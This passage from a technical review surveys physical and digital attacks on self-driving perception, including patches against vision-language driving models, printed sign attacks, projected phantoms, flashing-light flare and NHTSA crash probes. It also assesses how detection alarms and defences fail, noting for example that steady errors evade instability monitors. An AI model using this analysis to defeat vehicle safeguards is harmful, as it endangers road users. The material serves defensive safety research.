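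*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* gives direct evidence of long-lasting errors. It tested patches at a pedestrian crossing as well as on the motorway described earlier, and the average error length over both settings ranged from 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames. The researchers sampled one frame every half second, so these errors lasted roughly 3 to 4 seconds. In 3 seconds, a car travels about 25 metres at the 30 km/h used for the crossing and 71 metres at the 85 km/h used for the motorway.

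The exact run lengths are less certain. The motorway patch became visible from about 80 metres, which a car at 85 km/h covers in 3.4 seconds. That allows only seven samples, fewer than the highest average of 7.8, unless the car slowed down or the patch came into view earlier. The study counted unsafe recommendations, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian, rather than collisions.

The pixel attack in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* is further removed from driving, because it is tested on how a model describes the altered video. An attack counts as successful if the descriptions before and after it share less than half their words. By this measure, it succeeded on 84.2% of videos from the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset with Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model, and on 46.2% with Dolphins, a model trained for driving. However,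 a model can describe the same scene in different words, and the study doesn't report how much two descriptions of the same unaltered video differ. Against Dolphins, the stage designed to disrupt the links between frames added nothing on these videos, since changing individual frames alone succeeded on 46.9% of them. On a smaller set of scenes from nuScenes, that stage raised the success rate from 37.6% to 47.1%.

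### The distance to the car ahead

A driving system can also detect a vehicle in every frame and still misjudge how far away it is. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with the neural network from openpilot, which estimates the distance to the car ahead from camera images. They added pixel noise to that car in recorded motorway video, then tried several defences. The table gives the average error in metres under their strongest attack. A positive error means the system judged the car to be further away than it had without the attack.

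| Defence | 0–20 m away | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 | 8.43 | 8.11 | 8.49 |
| Random resizing, padding and noise | 5.04 | −0.20 | −11.56 | −21.25 |
| Retraining on a mixture of attacks | 5.84 | 2.91 | 3.42 | 1.47 |
| Restoring the image with a diffusion model | 4.98 | −1.05 | −3.90 | −3.77 |

All three defences removed most of the error at close range, but each had a serious drawback. Random changes to the image made distant cars seem more than 20 metres too close, which could cause needless braking. Retraining has the best results in the table, but the retrained network underestimated distances of 60–80 metres by 43 metres on images with mild random noise, which the original network had handled almost perfectly. Restoring an image with the diffusion model took 1 to 2 seconds, far too long for a moving car.

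Chen and colleagues didn't let the system drive, and a closed-loop test could have shown the attack to be more dangerous. An 8-metre error in the distance estimate would tend to make the car close the gap, and at close range the error grows to 34 metres. The car would then fail to correct itself, because each wrong decision would bring it to a place where its next estimate was worse. Openpilot might still avoid a crash if radar corrected the distance or the driver intervened.

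### What simulators leave out

Simulators can model rain and fog in very different ways. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), fog removed 5% of the car's lidar points and rain reduced the grip of its tyres. Neither changed a camera image, so the results don't apply to camera-based perception.

CARLA does change the image, but it controls weather through overall settings such as cloudiness and fog density. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) notes that, until recently, the simulator ran on an older graphics engine with limited photorealism. These limits could bias a test in either direction. A network trained on real images may make mistakes in simulated rain because the rain looks artificial. It may also do better than it would on a real road if the simulation leaves the windscreen clean. Driving the same route in clear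 simulated weather shows how well the network performs on artificial images in general, but not whether the rain is realistic.

The camera model matters just as much for attacks with light. A simulator that renders each frame at a single instant can't reproduce the stripes that a flickering lamp causes in a rolling-shutter camera. If the simulator uses a fixed exposure, it also leaves out the exposure adjustment that weakens a projected pattern in brighter surroundings. Nor can it reproduce the errors that pulsed light causes when a camera merges several exposures.

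Simulated traffic can be unrealistic too. In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that hand-designed traffic in CARLA can differ from real conditions, and they used the simulator to recreate traffic recorded at real junctions. This makes the other vehicles more realistic but doesn't improve the simulated camera.

Wang and colleagues' method avoids the problem of simulated images, because their detection rates came from film of real signs. Its main weakness is that it deletes detections at random, which would be fairly easy to fix. Researchers could film whole approaches to a sign under real shadows, projected light or rain, then replay each recorded sequence of detections and misses in the simulator, matched to the car's distance from the sign. The errors would then last as long as they do on the road, and researchers could see whether the simulated car still stopped.

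## Tests and incidents with cars on sale

Carmakers keep their perception software secret, so outsiders can usually judge it only by what appears on the dashboard and how the car drives. Researchers have tested cars on sale with printed signs, projected pictures and flashing lights. The main evidence on sun glare, fog and dust comes from crash reports.

### Altered signs and four commercial cars

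*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes an early successful attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. The researchers printed altered speed limit signs, designed without access to the car's software, that consistently fooled the car in real driving. They tested only one car, so they couldn't show whether others were equally easy to fool.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four of these five car models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They don't reveal which one they left out because of an agreement with the makers.

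The researchers reproduced three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) that use printed patches to hide a sign from a detector. They had no access to the cars' own detectors, so they computed each attack on two publicly available ones and hoped the patterns would also work on the cars. They then drove each car towards the sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Two of the cars could display stop signs and three could display speed limits. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern three times.

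All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. The attack never hid the sign in 28 of the 30 combinations. It worked in all three runs of the other two, but both involved the stop sign in the same car, which read the speed limit sign correctly under every pattern. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested their patterns on academic detectors they weren't designed for.

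Success rates on academic detectors also predicted poorly which attacks would work on the cars. FTE had the highest published rate (89.8%) but fooled none of them, while RP2 had the lowest (18.9%) and produced one of the two successes.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That estimate seems too high, because it includes every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four. They also didn't test any attacks that use light. Their tests took place in ambient light of 25,000 to 30,000 lux, where the projector from the *SLAP* experiments would have brightened the sign by only about 3%.

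### Cars that remember a sign

To find out why most of the attacks failed, Wang and colleagues parked each car, displayed a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, and removed it. After 20 to 60 seconds, they drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars behaved every time as if the sign were still there. A speed limit, for example, appeared on the dashboard as the car passed the spot. The fourth car did not retain the stop sign for 20 seconds.

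These three cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed it, whereas an ordinary tracker with R = 60 deletes an object after two seconds of missed detections. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car therefore has to prevent detection during the whole approach, while adding a false sign takes only one detection that lasts long enough for the car to store it.

Suppose a car can normally detect a sign from distance d, travels at speed v and takes t seconds to store what it detects. It then has m = d/(vt) chances to store the sign. If an attack succeeds with probability f at each chance, independently of the others, the probabilities for the whole approach are

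hiding a sign: f^m

adding a false sign: 1 − (1 − f)^m

With f = 50% and five chances, hiding works 3% of the time and adding works 97% of the time. Because f changes with distance, Wang and colleagues divide the approach into n equal stretches and multiply the results. For hiding, this gives

SysHA = Π (f_i)^(d/(nvt))

where f_i is the success rate in stretch i. They applied this measure to printed stop signs filmed outdoors, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times from 0.05 seconds to 1 second. The table compares it with the usual average over all distances.

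| Attack | Known detector, usual average | Known detector, with memory | Six other detectors, usual average | Six other detectors, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

SIB can also add a false sign. With memory included, this version succeeded 87.6% of the time on the known detector and 64.2% on the others, far more often than the version that hides a sign.

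Memory makes hiding attacks harder, but it probably doesn't explain why most of them failed on real cars. No pattern fooled the car without sign memory, and the only car that was fooled had it. A simpler explanation is that patterns computed on public detectors often don't work on commercial ones. Wang and colleagues call memory only a potential major factor.

The slow test speed also gave the cars more time to detect the sign. At 5 mph a car takes 13.4 seconds to cover 30 metres, but at 30 mph it takes 2.2 seconds. If an attack had a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, it would hide the sign for the whole approach 24% of the time at 5 mph and 79% of the time at 30 mph. An attack that failed on the car park roof might therefore do better on a road.

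SysHA can also count an attack as a failure even when the car detects the sign too late to stop. On the known detector, RP2 hid the sign in 65% of frames at 15–20 metres and in almost all frames beyond that, but in only 10% at 5–10 metres. The poor result at close range lowers RP2's score the most, but a car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop even with hard braking. Applying the same formula only to distances beyond 15 metres gives a success rate of about 85% if the car takes a second to store a sign, and about 20% if it takes a tenth of a second.

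The formula also treats errors in different stretches of road as independent, so it understates the effect a lasting shadow would have, as the tracker calculations do.

A car's memory for signs makes it even more important that a light disturbance starts early. A projector switched on when the car is 18 metres away may be too late, because the car may already have stored the sign. GhostStripe, the flickering-lamp attack, would also be at a disadvantage because it was weakest at long range. But GhostStripe changes what a sign appears to mean, while Wang and colleagues only tried to hide signs, so their tests don't show whether a later misreading would replace a stored sign.

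### Phantom images

A false object made with light can mislead a driving camera even if it appears only briefly. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi and colleagues showed brief images of people and signs to a Tesla Model X and to the Mobileye 630, an add-on camera that warns the driver. The Tesla braked for a picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road. It also stopped in the road when a stop sign appeared for a fraction of a second in a digital billboard advertisement. The Mobileye device gave false notifications for projected road signs.

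These images weren't adversarial perturbations, because the researchers didn't search for a pattern that would make a network err. A detector that labels a picture of a stop sign "stop sign" is in a sense correct, and the mistake is treating a flat picture as a real object. The experiment also shows that an error lasting only a few frames can affect driving if the system accepts new objects quickly or keeps them in memory. The software in those cars is now more than six years old, so the results don't show how a current Tesla would respond.

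### Flashing emergency lights

Flashing lights on emergency vehicles may cause errors without any attacker. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) began *PaniCar* with 16 documented crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. They recorded video with the cameras of seven driver-assistance products. Two were in cars, a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and a model from an unnamed maker, and the other five came from HP, Pelsee, AZDOME, Imagebon and Rexing.

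In the main test, the Tesla's front camera filmed a white Honda Civic fitted with red and blue emergency lights for 30 seconds, with the lights off for the first half and on for the second. Four open-source detectors found the car with a steady confidence above 0.9 while the lights were off, but their confidence fluctuated once the lights were on, dropping below 0.4 in three of them. In one pair of frames, one of the detectors, SSD, had a confidence of 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. Feldman and colleagues attribute the fluctuation to lens flare, which changes the distribution of light and dark in the image each time the lights flash. The effect occurred mainly in the dark.

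The detector repeatedly fails and recovers, so the effect on a tracker depends on how long each gap lasts. If the lights flashed twice a second and the detector recovered between flashes, no gap would exceed 18 frames at the Tesla camera's 36 frames per second. A tracker with R = 60 would keep the track through an 18-frame gap, but one with R = 5 might delete it. Rapid flashing could also prevent a track from forming. Feldman and colleagues report that adding trackers to the detectors didn't solve the problem.

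The study can't establish what caused the 16 crashes. It used the Tesla's camera but not its detector, and Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the car's own software may behave differently. They also note that investigators have identified driver distraction as a primary cause. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, replied to their findings that it knew of systems that "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present". Tesla replied that its programme for rewarding reports of security flaws doesn't cover adversarial changes to the environment. That reply doesn't address the safety problem, because emergency lights are an ordinary part of traffic.

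### The US investigation into glare, fog and dust

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which drivers must supervise at all times. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused a reported injury. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

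NHTSA completed this stage on 18 March 2026, having counted nine crashes, including the fatal one. Its closing summary (2026), published under the same title, contains the clearest official findings on how the system failed. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or didn't warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path".

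This is the closest the public record comes to showing a persistent error on the road. Losing a vehicle resembles a tracker deleting a track, and never detecting the vehicle resembles a tracker never starting one. Both failures suggest that perception was wrong for many frames in a row, though NHTSA doesn't publish how long the errors lasted. The comparison with a tracker is loose because recent versions of FSD are end-to-end models.

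NHTSA narrowed its question between the two stages. In 2024 it described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. It now concentrates on Tesla's degradation detection system, the software that should detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and alert the driver. Under this approach, FSD has to warn the driver early enough to take over, even if it can't see through fog.

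Tesla began work on an update to this software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The number of crashes may be higher than nine, because Tesla said gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently.

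NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it either closes an investigation or seeks a recall. The upgrade extends the case to about 3.2 million vehicles and adds six recent incidents that may be related, according to NHTSA's opening summary (2026). Tesla didn't immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment on the upgrade, according to TTNews.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. In several of them, NHTSA asked how long FSD takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after that it disengages. NHTSA also asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare.

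Other NHTSA requests concern what Tesla told drivers. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA asks for any studies behind that decision. It also questions 15 public statements, including a post by Tesla that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Tesla has said that a camera improvement called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of performance in glare. NHTSA asks for the test results and for Tesla's view of whether the improvement would have helped in each crash.

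This investigation does not cover most rain, because NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear. The agency notes that wipers may clear general rain and headlights may overcome darkness. The nine crashes therefore provide little evidence about how cameras perform behind a wet windscreen at night. By early December 2026, NHTSA appeared to have announced no outcome.

### Unexpected braking and other investigations

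A system that reacts more readily to faint or uncertain objects will miss fewer real ones but brake more often for objects that aren't there. In the July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla about this trade-off, including any changes that reduced false braking in poor visibility. The same day, NHTSA closed a separate inquiry, begun in 2022, into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). These actions suggest that NHTSA is more concerned about missed objects than about false braking.

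Like Tesla, comma.ai is under investigation. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that NHTSA is examining five crashes in which cars using openpilot hit stopped vehicles, killing three people and injuring 11 others. Openpilot followed strips of sunlight into cardboard barriers in the shadow experiment, and it misjudged distances under pixel noise. Those results make a perception error plausible, but hitting a stopped vehicle doesn't by itself show that light or weather contributed.

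NHTSA is also investigating whether Teslas using FSD break traffic laws. According to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency aims to assess whether FSD can accurately detect traffic signals, signs and lane markings, and whether it responds to them appropriately. A car that runs a red light may have failed to detect the signal or failed to respond to it correctly.

### What crash records can and can't show

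Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles would require the distance driven with FSD in glare, fog and dust, and a comparison with other cars in the same conditions. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help, but it hasn't asked Tesla to break down that mileage by visibility.

It can also be hard to tell whether the system or the driver was in control. NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before it. At 50 km/h, a car travels more than 200 metres in that time, so the driver could have taken over well before the impact. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a crash in Texas in which a Tesla hit a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way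 down, so a record showing only that Autopilot was in use would have been misleading.

Public crash reports rarely show what a driver-assistance system detected, even when it was in control. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. A false detection, a planning error or a mechanical fault could make a car stop like this, but Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) found that federal records were also redacted in three other cases.

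For each low-visibility crash, NHTSA has asked Tesla for annotated video, vehicle logs and pictures of the path that FSD planned, including the road users around it. Investigators could use these to tell whether the car never detected the vehicle ahead, or detected it and failed to brake. Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential, so the public may see less of this evidence than NHTSA does.

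None of NHTSA's documents on the nine crashes mentions anyone deliberately using light against a car's cameras. Feldman and colleagues discuss deliberate misuse of emergency lights only as a possible threat, and the 16 crashes they cite involved real emergency vehicles. The lack of reported attacks in these sources is weak evidence that they don't happen, because projected light leaves no trace and a crash report might record its effect only as glare or as a driver who failed to react.

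### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in May 2021. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Tesla's engineers reportedly warned Elon Musk, the chief executive, that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes. Electrek is openly critical of Tesla, but it also quotes Musk's reasons from private messages to its editor. Musk accepted that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision" but said no such radar existed. He argued that ordinary radar now added more noise than useful information, so a car would be safer without it.

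That argument has a real technical basis, because ordinary car radar locates objects only coarsely and can confuse a stopped car with a bridge or a sign above the road. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera doesn't, the software has to choose which reading to use, and a wrong choice means either needless braking or a collision. Electrek's editor replied that high-definition radars were already available, and reports that Musk didn't answer this point.

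Combining different kinds of sensor can help because they fail in different conditions. Low sun doesn't dazzle radar, and radio waves pass through fog and dust much better than visible light does. A flat picture of a pedestrian on the road wouldn't have a pedestrian's shape in lidar data. But lidar also relies on light, so thick fog weakens it too.

The nine crashes fit this case fairly well, because they happened in conditions that impair cameras, and a working radar might have registered the vehicles that FSD lost or never detected. But all nine involved a camera-only system, so they can't show how often a car with radar or lidar would have crashed in the same glare or dust. Radar also doesn't prevent every error of this kind, since some of the Autopilot crashes into emergency vehicles happened before Tesla removed radar from its cars.

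During the first stage of the investigation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", and NHTSA has now asked for the test records and messages behind it. The contents aren't public, so Electrek is guessing from the title when it concludes that the document almost certainly shows radar catching situations that cameras miss. NHTSA says only that the document appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system. It has also asked for any reduced-visibility tests Tesla ran before and after it switched to cameras alone. If Tesla ran the same tests both times, the results would be much closer to a controlled comparison than any count of crashes.

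## Defences and how well they worked

The simplest defence against an error in one frame is to take a majority vote across neighbouring frames. This removes scattered errors, but it fails when a shadow causes the same wrong answer for two seconds, because most of the frames in the vote are then wrong. Alarms triggered by unstable answers also miss these errors, because a stable wrong answer looks just like a correct one.

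### Voting and alarms for unstable answers

Suppose a system takes the majority answer over seven frames, and each frame has an independent 20% chance of giving the same wrong answer. The vote is wrong only 3.3% of the time. If the same share of wrong frames comes in spells lasting several seconds, the vote is wrong almost 20% of the time, so voting barely helps. Voting increases errors once most frames are wrong. With an independent 60% chance of error in each frame, the vote is wrong 71% of the time.

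The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes alarms that go off when an object keeps appearing and disappearing, or when its bounding box changes in an unusual way. Guo and colleagues tested a similar alarm against GhostStripe, their flickering-lamp attack. The alarm measures the entropy of the classifier's outputs in every window of 45 frames and goes off if the entropy in any window exceeds a threshold.

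The detector missed 73.3% of targeted attacks when its threshold was set to cause false alarms in less than 0.2% of attack-free sequences. A stricter setting missed 30.3%, with a false alarm rate of 5.3%, and the strictest missed 13.4%, with a false alarm rate of 19.5%. If each sign counts as one sequence, the strictest setting would give the driver a false alarm at about one sign in five. Untargeted attacks were easier to detect, with 27.8% missed at a false alarm rate of 1%.

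The alarm is therefore useful, but partly because GhostStripe doesn't produce the same wrong answer in every frame. The targeted version produced its chosen answer in an average of 83% of frames, whereas the real shadow that Zhong and colleagues filmed produced the same wrong answer in 95.9%. A steadier error would presumably escape the alarm more often. The false alarm rates come from simulated sequences of answers, so they don't show how often rain would set off the alarm.

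Some defences look for a change in what the system detects from one frame to the next. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) describes HUDSON, a defence for driving agents built on large language models. In one case study, the agent receives seven frames of data, and the attacker relabels a stop sign as a speed limit sign from the fourth frame onward. The agent detects the contradiction only because it has three correct frames for comparison. If a shadow already covers the sign when the sign comes into range, there is no such change to detect.

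### More frames to examine

A lasting disturbance also gives a detector more chances to catch it, so attacks that need a long error are harder to hide. If a detector has an independent 5% chance of spotting a projected pattern in each frame, it has a 95% chance of spotting it at least once in 60 frames.

This argument assumes that frames are independent, which is as unrealistic here as for trackers. False alarms also accumulate. A detector with an independent 1.5% false alarm rate per frame has a 60% chance of raising at least one false alarm within two seconds. Requiring several flagged frames in a row solves this only if the false alarms are scattered, and steady rain or a flickering street lamp could cause many in a row.

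Extra frames can help confirm a suspected attack. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* describes a defence against projectors that throw false images into a camera's lens. It checks whether such an image overlaps a detected object, then uses consistency over space and time to discard false alarms. When the defence was set so that the rates of missed attacks and false alarms were equal, both were 5% in the worst case.

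Extra frames help most when they contain evidence that no single frame has, such as an object's movement, but even movement can mislead. According to *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023), an earlier defence called AdvIT looks for adversarial noise that disrupts optical flow, and it can miss a patch that keeps the flow consistent from frame to frame. Real shadows and fixed projectors produce the same consistency because their patterns move properly with the surface they fall on.

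### Removing the stripes from a sign

GhostBuster, which Guo and colleagues designed to counter GhostStripe, detects the attack's stripes in the image, so it can work even when the classifier gives the same wrong answer in every frame. It checks the colour channels of the cropped sign image and marks rows where all the pixels change colour in the same direction. If these rows make up more than 10% of the image's height, it treats the sign as attacked. A neural network trained to turn striped signs into clean ones then restores the image before it goes to the classifier.

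The stripe detector caught 95.9% of attacked images from the road tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of clean ones. A neural network trained for the same task was perfect on synthetic images but caught only 73.8% of the real ones, so tests done only in simulation may overstate how well a defence works. The restorer made 70.8% of the misread images readable again, and the classifier still read all the clean signs correctly after restoration.

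On the recorded drives, the full defence eliminated every error in 5.8% of trials. Fewer than 10% of frames were wrong in 27.4% of trials, and fewer than 20% in 52.9%. The other 47.1% of trials had errors in at least a fifth of their frames. A fifth of a typical 238-frame approach is about 48 frames, or 1.6 seconds if they were consecutive. Voting could correct many of these errors if they were scattered, but the published figures don't show whether they were.

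GhostBuster's speed is more encouraging. Detection and restoration together took 24.4 milliseconds on a computer of the kind used in self-driving vehicles, within the 33 milliseconds between frames. The diffusion model that Chen and colleagues tested on openpilot needed 1 to 2 seconds. GhostBuster has much less to process because it cleans only the sign. It works only against stripes, so it does not protect against a shadow or an ordinary projector.

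### Comparing two cameras

Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2026), in *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*, combined voting with a second camera. One camera had a 50-degree field of view and the other a 25-degree field for distant objects. The defence has four steps:

1. It reduces the number of colour levels and smooths the image, to remove fine noise.
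2. It softens the detector's confidence scores.
3. In each frame, it uses the answers from the camera with the lower entropy, meaning the more confident one.
4. It takes a weighted vote over five to seven frames, giving sharper and higher-contrast frames more weight.

The defence, which combines voting with other steps, cut the attack success rate from 37.4% to 18.2%. This rate is the share of signs and traffic lights that the detector missed or misread under digital noise or disturbances such as glare, rain and dirt. It includes objects that the detector would have missed anyway, so some of the remaining 18.2% may be ordinary errors. Voting accounted for just under 3 points of the nearly 10-point gain in detection score, and the other steps accounted for the rest.

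Joshi and colleagues recognise that their voting window of about 0.2 seconds is much shorter than the disturbances they model, which last 2 to 5 seconds. They argue that making about 90 overlapping decisions during three seconds of glare makes the system more robust. But if the glare causes the same mistake in every frame, all 90 decisions will be wrong. Extending the window from 7 frames to 30 improved the detection score by only half a point and increased the delay from 0.23 seconds to one second. Even during the shorter delay, a car at 95 km/h travels 6 metres.

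The test could reveal little about long errors because its clips last one second, shorter than a single disturbance is meant to last. However, the 2025 version by Joshi and colleagues describes clips of at least 15 seconds. Some other figures also conflict, such as the share of highway errors caused by the voting delay, which appears as both 12.0% and 24.1%.

Choosing the camera with the more confident result is risky against a stable attack, because the attacked camera may give a wrong result with higher confidence than the other camera's correct one. GhostStripe, for instance, works best on telephoto cameras, so the narrow-view camera might be both the one under attack and the one with the more confident result.

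In a small physical test, the researchers photographed printed signs under 15 conditions, three times each. The disturbances succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 31.2% for digital versions. The similar rates suggest that the simulated disturbances are fairly realistic, but the test didn't measure how much the defence helps outdoors. It also left out night, snow, heavy rain and moving vehicles.

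Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, also compare cameras, but they train a network to raise an alarm instead of correcting the answer. The network takes images from three cameras with overlapping views, at two moments 0.05 seconds apart. One part compares the cameras and another compares the two moments. In the CARLA simulator, the network classified all 4,450 test samples correctly.

The network was tested against blur caused by sound waves that disturb a camera's stabiliser, electromagnetic interference with the camera's circuits, and false objects added digitally. None of these attacks used light or weather. The network had also trained on examples of all three, so it may have learned only what each looks like. A shadow on the road would be a harder test, because it appears in every camera that can see that stretch and looks almost unchanged 0.05 seconds later. A raindrop on one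 lens should be easier to detect, since the other cameras don't show it.

Sahu and colleagues also found that, without a defence, blurring every frame cut one agent's driving score from 100 to 0.1. Blurring every eleventh frame, about twice a second, cut it to 36, so the clean frames in between helped a lot but didn't make the car safe. These results come from a single route.

### Checking that an object moves like what it is

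A pattern on the back of a car may make a detector label the car "person", but it still moves like a car. Man and colleagues used this in PercepGuard, which classifies an object with a small neural network that receives only the position and size of the object's box over several frames. PercepGuard raises an alarm if this class differs from the detector's label. Because it doesn't use the pixels, the check is the same whether a sticker or a projector caused the error. A longer error also provides more movement to classify.

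In road tests, a monitor or projector displayed pictures and computed patterns on the back of a vehicle. PercepGuard, which also used the car's own speed, caught 43 of the 45 attacks. In the two it missed, both vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a believable speed for a pedestrian. The researchers held the street tests at night because daylight washed out the images from both the monitor and the projector.

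*PhySense* by Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) adds other physical cues and includes real driving tests. *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) goes further by letting movement influence how the network interprets an object's appearance. It produces two sets of probabilities for the label, P_v from appearance and P_k from movement, and measures their disagreement as

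E = D(P_k‖P_v) + D(P_v‖P_k)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If E exceeds 0.2, the system uses the label suggested by movement. Suppose appearance gives "person" a probability of 0.9 and "car" 0.1. If movement gives 0.8 and 0.2, E is 0.08 and the label stands. If movement gives 0.1 and 0.9, E is 3.5 and the label changes to "car".

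On recordings from nuScenes, this method corrected 92.1% of the labels that attacks had made wrong, compared with 86.5% for PhySense, and took 19 milliseconds instead of 42. The tests included simulated projector attacks in the style of *SLAP*. For the smallest projected patterns, the share of labels corrected rose from 72.8% to 83.5%.

The method relies partly on jitter, the small frame-to-frame shaking of an object's box under attack. A steady shadow may cause less jitter than a computed pattern, and rain may increase jitter without any attack. Hard braking by a real vehicle also briefly raised E to the threshold. The tests didn't measure performance in bad weather separately.

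A more basic limit of movement checks is that they need a tracked, moving object. If fog hides a pedestrian completely, the detector produces no box to check. A stop sign misread as a speed limit sign grows and drifts across the image in the same way under either label, so its movement doesn't reveal the error. These methods therefore don't cover the two errors that light and weather have caused most often in published tests, missed objects and misread signs.

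### Changing the camera

A global shutter would remove the stripes that GhostStripe depends on, so the attacker could only tint the image evenly. Guo and colleagues also mention sensors that expose their lines in a shuffled order, which would scatter the stripes. Both options make the camera more expensive, and neither helps against attacks that use a projector or a shadow.

Varying the exposure slightly wouldn't be enough to stop GhostStripe, because the attack tolerated large errors in its estimate of the exposure as long as the real exposure stayed below 1/500 of a second. An exposure of 1/250 of a second would stop the targeted attack, and the extra motion blur may be small. If a car is travelling at 50 km/h and its camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side moves less than 2 pixels in the image during that exposure. A telephoto camera with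 four times the focal length would blur the sign by nearly 7 pixels, and bumps and turns would add more. In bright daylight, the camera would also need a smaller aperture or a darkening filter to avoid overexposure.

Exposure makes no difference to the balance between projected and ambient light, because it multiplies both equally.

Infrared filters are the most direct defence against light that people can't see, though they add cost and affect night vision. They would block attacks such as the hidden display that *The Spectrum Strikes Back* tested on 12 models at distances of up to 20 metres. For rain and dirt, the equivalent defence is cleaning the lens, but the air jet that Sabry and colleagues tested was only partly successful.

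### Adding cameras, sensors and maps

A second camera helps against an attack tuned to the first, but Guo and colleagues point out that Apollo relies mainly on its telephoto camera for traffic lights, with a wide-angle one as backup, so an attacker could concentrate on the telephoto. Joshi and colleagues put the extra hardware for their two-camera system at $400–$600 per vehicle. The cameras also need recalibrating every 500 km or every month. After 2,000 km, calibration errors had reduced the detection score from 79.8 to 76.5. Most problems in the scene itself, such as shadows, projected patterns and fog, affect both cameras.

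Radar and lidar can help find a vehicle hidden by glare, but they can't read a speed limit sign. A detailed map can supply the meaning and position of a sign in any light, so it is probably the strongest defence for permanent signs. It can't show a pedestrian crossing the road, however. Guo and colleagues object that such maps are expensive to make and update, don't cover every road and can miss temporary signs at roadworks.

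### Mathematical guarantees

Training on random snow made optical flow networks steadier, but a network can still fail on snow that nobody tested. A mathematical guarantee would rule out such failures within a stated range. For one image x with the right answer y, it proves that

f(render(x, θ)) = y for every θ in a set Θ

where θ describes the change in light or weather. For brightness and contrast, θ can be just two numbers, a and b, with each pixel value v becoming av + b.

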